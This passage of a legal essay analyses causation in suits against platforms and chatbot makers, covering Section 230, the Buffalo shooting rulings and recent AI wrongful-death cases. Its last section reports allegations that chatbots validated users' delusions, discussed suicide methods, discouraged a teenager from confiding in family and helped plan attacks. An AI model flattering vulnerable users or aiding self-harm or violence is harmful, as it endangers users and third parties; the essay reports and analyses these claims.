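The Shapley value also divides the four joint acts equally by convention, and the result depends on how we list the causes. Suppose we list the ranking as two features, a high weight on replies and a preference for long videos, and the four joint acts require both features and the content. Each of the three causes then gets a third of those acts, so the content's share falls from 3 to 1 + 4/3 = 2.33. The two ranking features together get 2.67, which makes the ranking's share the larger one, although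 the platform and the number of acts haven't changed.

The split also doesn't determine whether Section 230 applies. In the invented table, the ranking does harm only when there is extremist content to rank. Under *Force* and *M.P.*, a claim about that harm is a claim about publishing, so the company would win even though four out of six acts would not have happened without the ranking. Congress chose to protect publishers from some claims about harm they contribute to.

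It is more useful to find out how the design had its effect. Suppose the man who assaulted a shopkeeper watched far more videos about the imaginary plot because autoplay kept supplying them. His lawyers would be complaining about what the videos contained, and they would probably lose under *Force*. If autoplay instead kept him awake night after night, and he lost his job and stopped seeing his friends, they could argue that the design had damaged him before the videos persuaded him. That resembles the dissenters' argument in *Patterson*. Lawyers would need viewing logs for the first claim, and the times of his sessions, work records and testimony from friends for the second. Many real cases will involve both effects, and a court can't separate them by looking at total viewing time.

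### Feeds that respond only to behaviour

A company that loses the argument over Section 230 can still invoke the First Amendment. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a platform's removal or demotion of posts it disapproves of as protected expression. But in a footnote, the Court left open whether that protection extends to feeds that respond "solely to how users act online" and apply no standards to the content. Lindley held that this exception did not cover the Buffalo case, because the families alleged that the platforms had chosen material to maximise the shooter's engagement. The New York State Attorney General replied that the platforms did this by tracking his behaviour, which is how the feeds described in the footnote work.

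In August 2026, a federal judge in California considered this question when Meta, Google and TikTok asked for an order blocking a state law's rules on "addictive feeds". The law defines these as feeds that select or rank users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. Companies may not knowingly provide one to a minor without a parent's consent, and the default limit is an hour a day. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) refused to block the rules because the companies had not shown that their feeds express anything. Each company said its feed conveyed a message like "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that the companies only predict what will keep someone engaged, so the feed is "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests.

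*A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Judge Davila's example of a platform that shows someone cat videos because its software predicts that the person will watch, not because its executives think cats are good. Davila wrote that banning posts about self-harm is different because that decision has a "moral valence".

Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that it makes no sense to protect a decision to block a post but not a decision to recommend one. Calvert's *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026) adds that the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful material they enjoy. The companies pointed out that their employees had chosen engagement as the objective, but Davila did not think this made the result expressive.

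Companies have a point when they compare a feed to a mirror of its users' interests. But a feed that reflects what people react to can differ greatly from one that reflects what they care about, as the survey of X users suggests, and the company chooses how much weight each signal gets. The comparison could also hurt claimants, because a company that only shows people their own interests can more easily deny having changed them.

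The order is preliminary, and the answer may differ between platforms. In an earlier challenge to the same law, a federal appeals court described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila also refused to block the rules while the companies appeal.

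If other courts agree with Davila's order, a company could lose the protection of both Section 230 and the First Amendment, which Lindley thought impossible. Many lawyers had expected a platform that lost Section 230's protection to gain the First Amendment's, but Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* suggests that the order calls this into question. Claimants can't combine the order with *Anderson*, however, because *Anderson* depends on the feed being the company's own speech, while the order depends on its not being speech at all. A claimant who relies on the order would need to use the reasoning in *Lemmon* to get past Section 230.

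### Ranking as control in Germany

European law has no exact equivalent of Section 230. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform is not liable for illegal material that users post if it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly after finding out. On 17 September 2026, a regional court in Frankfurt held that Meta had lost this protection for fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Unknown people had used the logo of a German finance portal and the name and picture of its founder to promote investments that were probably fraudulent. *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges reasoned that Meta's ad auction and feed ranking gave it control over the content.

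The court ordered Meta to stop the advertisements, pay compensation and disclose what it had earned from them, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Alman mahkemesi, Meta’yı platformlarındaki "dolandırıcılık amaçlı reklamlar"dan sorumlu tuttu* reports. The judgment was not yet final when Nicolas (2026) described it later that month in *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*.

In *Force*, the American court treated ranking as part of publishing, so the company kept its protection, whereas in Frankfurt ranking was the reason the company lost it. Under the German reasoning, a court also doesn't have to separate design from content, because a platform that controls content through its design is responsible for that content.

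Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, notes that the judges relied on a ruling by the EU's highest court, and objects that a platform can rank a post automatically without knowing what it contains. If ranking counts as control, platforms would have to know about every illegal item they display. Johnson expects them to use ranking less, which would hurt users and small advertisers, while the fraudsters go unpunished.

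This objection is strong against a general rule for ranked posts, but weaker on the facts of this case. The portal says that it reported about 260 such advertisements to Meta in August 2024 alone and that removal took up to 62 days. If so, the court could have held Meta liable for many of them under the ordinary rule about knowledge, without relying on the ranking. Meta can also check who buys its advertising space, but it can't check the authors of billions of ordinary posts in the same way. A ruling limited to advertisements would be easier to defend, but the reasoning about feed ranking could apply to far more than advertisements.

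The case was also simpler than most claims about recommenders because the portal and its founder were the claimants. The misuse of their names and pictures harmed them as soon as the advertisements appeared, even if nobody believed the advertisements. An investor who lost money would have to prove more, since their own decision to pay came between the advertisement and the loss.

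## Deciding whether a person's own act breaks the chain

Suppose the shopkeeper's lawyers get past Section 230 and prove that a careful recommender would have shown the man far fewer videos about the imaginary plot, and that he would then probably not have attacked. They can still lose if the court accepts the company's argument that the assault was a superseding cause, a later act so independent or extraordinary that it ends the earlier actor's liability. This defence concerns proximate cause, so the company can raise it without denying that the videos made a difference.

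### From free choice to foreseeable risk

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of the idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. As the flames are dying, someone else deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. We say the person who poured the petrol burned down the forest, because they revived the fire on purpose. If an ordinary breeze had revived it, we would say the man with the cigarette did. Hart and Honoré's principle is that we stop tracing the cause of a harm further back when we reach a free, deliberate and informed act intended to bring it about.

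Threats, childhood, serious mental illness and ignorance can all make an act less than free or informed. If a nurse injects a poison because someone switched the labels, we still have to ask whether that person caused the harm. Unlike the nurse, the man who attacked the shopkeeper knew what he was doing to his victim, although he was wrong about the plot.

Hart and Honoré also accepted that people can be liable for giving someone else a reason or an opportunity to do harm, even if they didn't cause the harm in this strict sense. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator left a client's house unlocked when he went out, and had to pay for what a thief took because the purpose of locking the door was to prevent theft.

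The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law that judges often follow, makes this second idea the general rule. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or permits it. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, and section 34 applies the same limit when another person's independent act is also a cause. In the usual illustration, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, so the hunter would be liable for a gunshot wound but not for the toe. On this approach, a person can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime if the risk of such a crime was part of what made the person's own conduct careless.

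Whether a user's violent act breaks the chain depends on how the claimant describes the platform's carelessness. If the platform kept suggesting channels that its own staff had flagged for inciting violence, an assault is clearly one of the risks that made its conduct careless. If the complaint is that autoplay keeps teenagers awake, the obvious risks are exhaustion and depression, and an attack on a stranger seems to fall outside them.

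This creates a problem for American claimants. Section 230 gives them a reason to leave extremist content out of the claim, but that content is what makes violence foreseeable. Focusing a claim more on design makes it easier to get past the statute but harder to prove causation.

New York's test comes from *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980). A contractor had put only a flimsy barrier around a hole in the street. A driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, crashed into the site and hit a worker, who was badly burned by boiling enamel. The court said a later act can break the chain if it is "extraordinary under the circumstances", not foreseeable in the normal course of events, or far removed from the defendant's conduct. The seizure didn't break the chain, because a proper barrier would have guarded against cars entering the site, and the contractor didn't need to foresee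 why a car might do so. The court added that a jury usually decides such questions.

### Acts that left the earlier party liable

In July 1970, a Los Angeles radio station owned by RKO General sent a disc jockey driving around the area, announced where he was going, and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour and forced another driver off the road, killing him. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The teenagers' choice to speed did not relieve the station of liability, because the risk that young listeners would race each other was what made the contest careless.

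*Weirum* helps claimants only up to a point. The station rewarded people for getting somewhere first, whereas a recommender is built to keep people watching. The drivers also didn't mean to hurt anyone, so even Hart and Honoré's principle would not have protected the station. California courts have since applied the case narrowly. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), children had attacked a nine-year-old girl in a way that resembled a scene in a recent television film. The court ruled for the broadcaster because the film had not urged anyone to act.

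A defendant can also be liable for harm caused by someone else's intentional crime. In *Nallan v. Helmsley-Spear* (1980), a gunman shot a man in the lobby of a Manhattan office building while the attendant was elsewhere. There had been 107 reported crimes in the building in the previous 21 months, ten of them against people. New York's highest court held that a jury could find that the owner should have foreseen an attack, even though nobody could have predicted who the attacker or the victim would be.

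The same court reached a similar result in *Turturro v. City of New York* (2016). A driver going at least 54 miles an hour in a 30-mile-an-hour zone hit a 12-year-old cyclist, and later pleaded guilty to assault. The court upheld a verdict that found the city 40% responsible, because it had received repeated complaints about speeding on that road and hadn't properly studied how to slow the traffic.

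Verdicts against publishers for other people's violence are much rarer. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against a magazine that had printed a "gun for hire" advertisement. A man used it to find someone to kill his business partner. The advertisement came close to offering to commit the crime, which very few recommended videos do.

### The Buffalo shooting

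On 14 May 2022, Payton Gendron, who was 18, drove more than 200 miles from Conklin, New York, to a supermarket in a mostly Black part of Buffalo. He fired about 60 shots from a semi-automatic rifle, killing ten Black people and wounding three other people. He streamed the attack on Twitch, Amazon's live video service. *Jury selection to begin in federal hate crimes trial over Buffalo, N.Y.* (Tang, 2026) reports that video showed him apologising to a white employee he had shot in the leg.

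According to Lindley, Gendron planned the attack for months. He believed in the "Great Replacement", a conspiracy theory that immigrants and people of colour are deliberately replacing white populations. The planning and the apology are strong evidence that he knew what he was doing and chose whom to kill.

The evidence about how the platforms affected him is less clear. In 2023 he told a court that he "believed what I read online and acted out of hate", as Peltz (2026) reports in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. In his diary he called himself an addict, wrote that his mental health had "seriously degraded", and asked himself why he was still on his phone at two in the morning. His words support the claim that he used the platforms compulsively and was influenced by what he read, but they don't show which posts a recommender had selected.

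In October 2022 the New York attorney general's office concluded that fringe sites, especially 4chan, had radicalised the Buffalo gunman. 4chan is an anonymous message board, and the families who sued accepted in their complaints that it has no recommendation algorithm. At a trial, the families would therefore have had to show what YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Reddit added to what he found there. The courts never examined this, because they decided the case by assuming that all the families' allegations were true.

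Gendron pleaded guilty to the state charges and is serving life without parole. His federal trial, in which he could receive the death penalty, is scheduled to start on 7 December 2026, according to WKBW's *Timeline* (2026). His lawyers don't dispute his guilt and will offer evidence for sparing his life. Some of that evidence may bear on how free his choice was, but the jury will decide his punishment, not whether anyone else should pay damages.

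### The rulings in *Patterson v. Meta*

The trial judge let the families' claims go ahead in 2024. In July 2025 an appeal court dismissed them by three votes to two, mainly under Section 230. Lindley held, as an alternative ground, that a claim based only on addiction would fail because Gendron's crimes were unforeseeable and broke the causal chain.

He cited New York cases for the causation test, including *Turturro*, in which the driver's crime did not break the chain. He did not cite *M.P. v. Meta*, the Charleston church case, on causation, though he had followed it on Section 230. The two dissenters would have left causation to a jury.

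The families appealed again. Their lawyers argued in Gupta Wessler's *Opening brief* (2026) that the platforms were addictive regardless of content and that the complaints therefore adequately alleged proximate cause. The first issue listed in the New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) was whether social media platforms count as products.

On 23 November 2026 that court, the state's highest, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three. It rejected the claims against Twitch, Discord, Amazon and 4chan because the complaints didn't specify what was addictive about those services. The majority rejected the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit on causation. It held that Gendron's actions were not a natural and foreseeable consequence of how the companies designed and ran their platforms, and were as a matter of law "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain".

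The words "as a matter of law" mean that no reasonable jury could decide otherwise, so the families never got to search the companies' files for evidence. In an unsigned opinion of only six paragraphs, the majority says little about why the shooting counts as extraordinary. Goldman speculates that the dissent was going to be the majority opinion until Judge Caitlin Halligan changed sides.

In a footnote, the majority limited the ruling to the "unusual facts of this case", in which the addictive features had allegedly harmed the shooter "rather than the plaintiffs directly". A New York teenager with a claim like K.G.M.'s can therefore still sue. That limit is sensible, but the test for foreseeability doesn't normally consider who was hurt. The victims in *Weirum*, *Nallan* and *Turturro* were third parties too.

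Halligan, whose vote decided the case, accepted that the families had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products". The three dissenters agreed, so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the claim. Halligan then gave four reasons why the claim still failed.

First, the attack was "painstakingly planned and extraordinarily violent". The planning matters under Hart and Honoré's principle because Gendron had months to stop. It is weaker evidence that the attack was unforeseeable, because planning is normal for this kind of crime. In a 2018 study of active shooters, the FBI found that about three quarters of those whose planning time it could determine had planned for at least a week.

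Second, Halligan knew of no court that had held that provocative content proximately caused a violent crime. *Braun* comes close, but it concerned an advertisement for a gunman's services, not material that persuaded someone to become a gunman. The lack of precedent is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the next claim is wrong, especially since Section 230 has ended many such cases before a court could consider causation.

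Third, and most important, she feared that liability would "sweep broadly" if proximate cause could be based on a correlation between using social media and some users' harmful acts.

Her fourth reason was that the claims depended partly on racist content, which the families acknowledged was a necessary link. That matters for Section 230, but it supports finding the violence foreseeable. A company has more reason to fear violence when it serves a sleepless teenager racist and violent material than when it serves him cooking videos.

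Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the three dissenters, would have let the claims go ahead. Dunya News' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) reports her view that juries should decide whether the prevalence of mass shootings put the companies on notice that their products and failure to warn about them could trigger such violence.

Rivera seems right that a jury should decide. If a jury may judge whether a landlord should have foreseen a gunman, it should probably be allowed to judge whether YouTube should have. A jury might still have ruled for the companies. But counting the trial judge, 13 New York judges have ruled on the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit, and only seven voted to dismiss. Such a close split casts doubt on the premise that no reasonable person could disagree with the dismissal's conclusion.

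### Knowing help in *Twitter v. Taamneh*

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled on a claim that technology companies had aided and abetted a terrorist attack. It did not decide that recommendations don't cause terrorism, though people often cite the case as though it did. On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that makes people liable for aiding and abetting certain acts of terrorism by knowingly giving substantial help. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms and that the recommendation algorithms had spread its posts.

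The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. Aiding and abetting requires someone to take part in a wrong consciously and culpably, as a getaway driver does. The algorithms matched the group's posts with likely viewers, as they did with all other content, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The companies were at most distantly connected to the crime, and failing to stop the group's supporters did not amount to aiding and abetting.

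Liability for negligence doesn't require such knowledge. The decorator who left the door unlocked didn't know the thief or want to help him, so he could not have been an accomplice, but he still had to pay. *Taamneh* therefore doesn't settle a negligence claim over a feed. The Court also left open the possibility that a company sometimes has a duty to remove customers who use its service for crime.

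*Fields v. Twitter* (2018), an earlier case under the same law, did deal with causation. The families of two American contractors murdered in Jordan argued that the Islamic State's attacks were a foreseeable result of Twitter letting it have accounts. A federal appeals court held that foreseeability wasn't enough under that statute and required some direct relationship between Twitter's conduct and the deaths. This test is stricter than the Restatement's, and it comes from the wording of one statute.

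### Foreseeing that some users will kill

No platform can tell which of its users will kill. Suppose a company had a method far better than any that exists, one that detected 99% of future attackers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. Among a million viewers, eight of them future attackers, it would flag about 10,000 people, and more than 99.9% of those people would never attack anyone. If the law required a company to foresee which user would attack, no platform would ever be liable for violence by a user who hadn't announced it.

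Predictions about a large group can be much more reliable. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 receptive viewers committed an average of three more assaults a year because of the videos. If the extra assaults occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

Each of those viewers has a 3 in 10,000 chance of committing an assault because of the videos. A company that knew these figures could be almost certain that its videos would lead to an assault, even though any particular viewer would almost certainly not commit one.

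Negligence law already accepts this kind of statistical foresight. The city in *Turturro* didn't know which driver would speed, and the landlord in *Nallan* didn't know who would come into the lobby. It would be especially odd to require more specific foresight for recommenders, because they predict groups better than individuals and their owners profit from those predictions.

Several of the companies had also been specifically warned. In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Two months later Facebook, Google and other companies joined the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments that included reviewing algorithms that might drive users towards violent extremist content. Gendron modelled his attack on the one in Christchurch. Companies that had publicly promised to help prevent such attacks would have difficulty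 arguing that his was extraordinary.

The best objection is that a company learns almost nothing from knowing that some of its users will kill. If one person in 20,000 commits a murder each year, a service with 200 million users has 10,000 murderers among them, and so would a supermarket chain with as many customers. Negligence requires a company to foresee the additional violence that its carelessness would cause. As reported, Rivera's argument is open to this objection, because the prevalence of mass shootings doesn't show that feeds contribute to them. The Christchurch Call is better evidence, since it connects algorithms to violent extremism. But it concerned extremist content, while the families had to base their claim on autoplay, notifications and other features that keep people online.

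The landlord and the city also had better information than a platform does. Building owners know that an attendant deters intruders, and engineers know how to slow traffic. Nobody has measured how much any change to a feed would reduce serious violence, as the experiments described earlier show. A company might suspect in 2022 that its feed was dangerous without good reason to think that removing autoplay would prevent a murder.

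New York's highest court faced a comparable argument in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). People shot with illegally obtained handguns, and relatives of those killed, argued that manufacturers should have known that careless distribution would put guns in criminals' hands. The court ruled for the manufacturers because it was wary of "limitless liability". It also noted that several links separated a manufacturer from a shooting, and that the evidence didn't show to what extent more careful marketing would have helped. It left open whether a duty might arise in a different case. A platform has a more direct relationship with its users than a gun maker has with the person who ends up with a stolen gun, but the effect of a feed on violence is even harder to measure.

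Halligan's worry about unlimited liability concerns both damages and lawsuits. Damages are limited if courts require proof of causation. In the invented example, a million viewers commit about eight assaults a year. Only the four by receptive viewers have a probability of causation above 50%, so the company would have to pay in about four cases, and only if it had been careless. A correlation between watching and violence would not be enough to make it pay in any of them.

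The number of lawsuits is harder to limit. Most young attackers have spent years on social media, so after almost any attack a lawyer could allege that a feed had contributed. Companies would have to hand over documents and pay experts before a court could dismiss the weak claims. To avoid this, they might remove lawful posts about immigration, religion or war that a dangerous person could act on. Ordinary users would lose a good deal, and the removals might prevent very little violence.

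Treating every murder as unforeseeable is a crude way to avoid these costs, since it also protects a company that ignored a precise warning. A court could instead require a claimant to identify, at the start, a warning the company received about this kind of violence, a precaution it failed to take, and some evidence that this attacker saw what the precaution would have removed. Many claims would fail that test, and the Buffalo families' claims might have too, because the families would have needed a warning that connected the addictive features to violence. But the court would then have dismissed their claims for a reason that a better-documented case could overcome.

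This approach is risky because most of the warnings are in the companies' own files. A claimant who can't see those files before the court decides may lose a good case, and a company that never studies the risk will have fewer warnings to disclose. Courts could reduce the problem by ordering a limited release of safety research before ruling. If a company carelessly failed to study the risk, courts could also treat it as knowing what a reasonable study would have found, which is close to how negligence law treats manufacturers.

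### What to ask about the person who acted

1. **How free was the act?** An investigator should look at age, mental illness, threats and what the person understood. Compulsive use of an app doesn't by itself make a later assault involuntary, since a man can be unable to put down his phone and still be able to leave a shopkeeper alone. The answer may differ for suicide. In *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), a surgeon killed himself seven months after a car crash had damaged his brain. New York's highest court held that a jury could find the other driver responsible if the injury had left him unable to resist the impulse, even though the impulse wasn't sudden.

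2. **How planned was it?** Purchases, maps, drafts and messages can show when someone formed an intention and how many chances there were to abandon it. Long planning makes the act look more like the person's own. But the investigator should also compare the plan's dates with the viewing logs. If the man decided to attack in March and the recommender first showed him the videos in April, it can't have caused the decision, though it may have hardened it. If it kept supplying such videos throughout the planning, the length of the planning is much less helpful to the company.

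3. **How foreseeable was it?** The question covers this kind of harm to this kind of victim, given what the company knew or should have known at the time. Internal research, reports from users and earlier attacks that followed a similar pattern are all relevant. An attack that seems inevitable afterwards may have looked very unlikely beforehand, so documents from before the attack deserve more weight than what employees say after it. If the man had posted the shopkeeper's address and a threat, and other users had reported it, the company could have foreseen an attack by him in particular, and the statistical argument would be unnecessary.

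4. **Who was hurt?** Courts have been more willing to let users sue over their own injuries than to let anyone else sue. The difference affects claims about money as well as violence. In November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. In 2024 a federal judge in the same state had let similar claims by school districts go ahead, so even here the line isn't fixed. The shopkeeper has a stronger case than a school district in one respect, because he suffered the physical injury himself. His difficulty is that another man chose to inflict it.

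## Judging harm done by people advised by a chatbot

Suppose the man who assaulted a shopkeeper had spent those months talking to a chatbot instead of watching videos. He types that the shopkeeper is part of the plot, and the replies support his belief. Later he asks when the shop is quiet and gets an answer. He is still a human intermediary, but the steps that led to the assault look different.

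| Link | Recommender | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Mostly predicted clicks, watch time and replies | Mostly answers that people or grading software rate highly |
| Ranking | The software orders items that other people made | The model writes the reply |
| Exposure | Logs show what appeared on the screen | The log contains both sides of the conversation |
| Change in belief or state | Investigators need messages and testimony from elsewhere | The user's own dated messages may show it |
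| Act | A user has no reason to tell a feed about a plan | A user may discuss the plan while making it |

### The company's own words

An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, concludes that Section 230 doesn't protect AI companies in wrongful death cases. That is probably right for ordinary replies, which the company's own model writes. A company might invoke Section 230 when a reply quotes someone else's web page. The company would have more trouble arguing that its model only recombines other people's writing, because the model would still have helped create the reply.

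The shopkeeper's lawyers could therefore base their claim on the violent content, whereas with the feed they had to play it down.

Plaintiffs would still have to deal with the First Amendment. The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini guided his son on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. The suit describes this as part of a series of delusions that ended in Gavalas's suicide (O'Brien, 2026). MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports Google's argument that the claims are about the chatbot's output, not its design, and that courts have consistently refused to apply product liability to ideas.

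In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as technical tools. A chatbot's reply is text, like a book, but people often use it as a tool for dealing with their own situation, so both sides can cite the case.

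If a man assaults a shopkeeper after a chatbot answers his question about that shopkeeper, the reply is easier to connect to the assault than a video that a million people watched. However, the man asked for the reply, which supports the argument that he was already looking for a reason or a method. A reply can still do harm when the user asked for it, because training on users' approval can favour replies that tell vulnerable people what they want to hear.

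The company may also have seen warning signs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee suicides among its users, but it can still argue that it couldn't tell which users would die. That argument is weaker if its staff or software had flagged the user who died.

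### Suicide as a superseding cause

Many American courts have treated suicide as a superseding cause, reasoning that the person who dies chooses the act. Under this rule, a defendant whose carelessness contributed to a suicide is not liable. Courts have made exceptions when the defendant's wrongdoing left the person unable to resist the impulse, as in *Fuller v. Preis*, and when the defendant had a duty to keep the person safe, as a jail or a psychiatric hospital does.

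The Washington Supreme Court rejected the rule in *Scott v. Amazon* in February 2026. Four people had killed themselves with a toxic chemical bought on Amazon's website, and a lower court had dismissed their families' claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fails to Stop Reinstated Teen Suicide Substance Claims* (2026), the higher court concluded that suicide did not bar the claims and that Amazon had a duty to take reasonable care when selling the chemical. Amazon had argued that it didn't know buyers were likely to use the chemical this way. EPIC, a privacy group, answered that Amazon's extensive customer data gave it greater insight into how customers would use products. This argument is stronger against a chatbot company, because users may tell the chatbot directly what they intend to do.

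Most of the chatbot suits are in California, where a different precedent helps the companies. *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) concerned a young man who killed himself after pastors counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to a professional, and a chatbot isn't a therapist either. But the families accuse the companies of making the danger worse, which is different from failing to rescue someone.

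***Garcia v. Character Technologies.*** Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that the company had designed predatory chatbots for minors and that they led to his death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the app's output was speech. She did not rule on whether the app caused the death. No jury decided that question either, because Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

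***Raine v. OpenAI.*** Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a farewell note. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

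OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. According to Wikipedia's article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company also argues that he consulted a suicide forum, said that his family had ignored his attempts to reach out, and got answers by pretending that his questions were about a fictional character. His parents allege that ChatGPT had suggested the fictional framing.

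His history shows that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, but not that he would have died that April without it. The referrals are evidence of care, but also evidence that the software detected danger more than 100 times and that the conversations continued.

In February 2026, a California court combined the suit with others as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Five of the eight suits discussed in the request to combine them concern deaths, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 2026, none of the suits had produced a verdict on causation.

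### Killings by users

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both of their estates have sued. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the estates allege that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

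Her estate's suit, one of the combined cases in San Francisco, concerns the killing, and his estate's suit, in federal court, concerns his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI argued the federal case was too similar to the other one, but a judge let both continue in April 2026. The judge noted that causing her death and causing his suicide were not necessarily the same question. The log could support her estate's claim better than his, because replies about his mother bear directly on the killing, while his suicide might have followed from having just killed her.

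Under Hart and Honoré's principle, a seriously deluded person's act is less free, so it is less likely to break the causal link between the chatbot's replies and Soelberg's attack on his mother. But OpenAI can argue that someone so ill might have attacked her anyway. A chat log could help by showing whether he suspected her before the replies supported the idea.

**Florida State University.** In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at the university. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that the widow of one victim alleges ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and that a survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the company's argument that it could not have known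 what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

The argument about duty has a solid basis in American law, which doesn't normally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he would kill a young woman, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an intended victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood.

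A chatbot company lacks a therapist's training and knowledge of the patient. Many users write violent stories or say things in anger, and reporting them all would send the police to many harmless people. The plaintiffs can answer that no special relationship is necessary when the defendant's own product helped create the danger. This answer is strong if ChatGPT encouraged the attack or helped plan it, and much weaker if it gave facts that any search engine would have supplied.

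**Tumbler Ridge.** On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted banning her ChatGPT account because of how she used it. She got around the ban by opening another account.

*OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that OpenAI debated telling the police months before the attack and decided against it. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI said after the shooting that the account had not met its threshold for notifying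 the police, a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

Families filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September. The survivors accuse OpenAI of "substantial assistance and encouragement", a phrase from the law of aiding and abetting. Unlike the companies in *Taamneh*, OpenAI had noticed this particular user. But it banned her account, which is hard to describe as consciously helping her to kill, so negligence looks like the better claim.

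In its motions of September 2026, OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It adds that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This argument is about where to hold the trial, but OpenAI may also point to these factors as other causes of the shooting.

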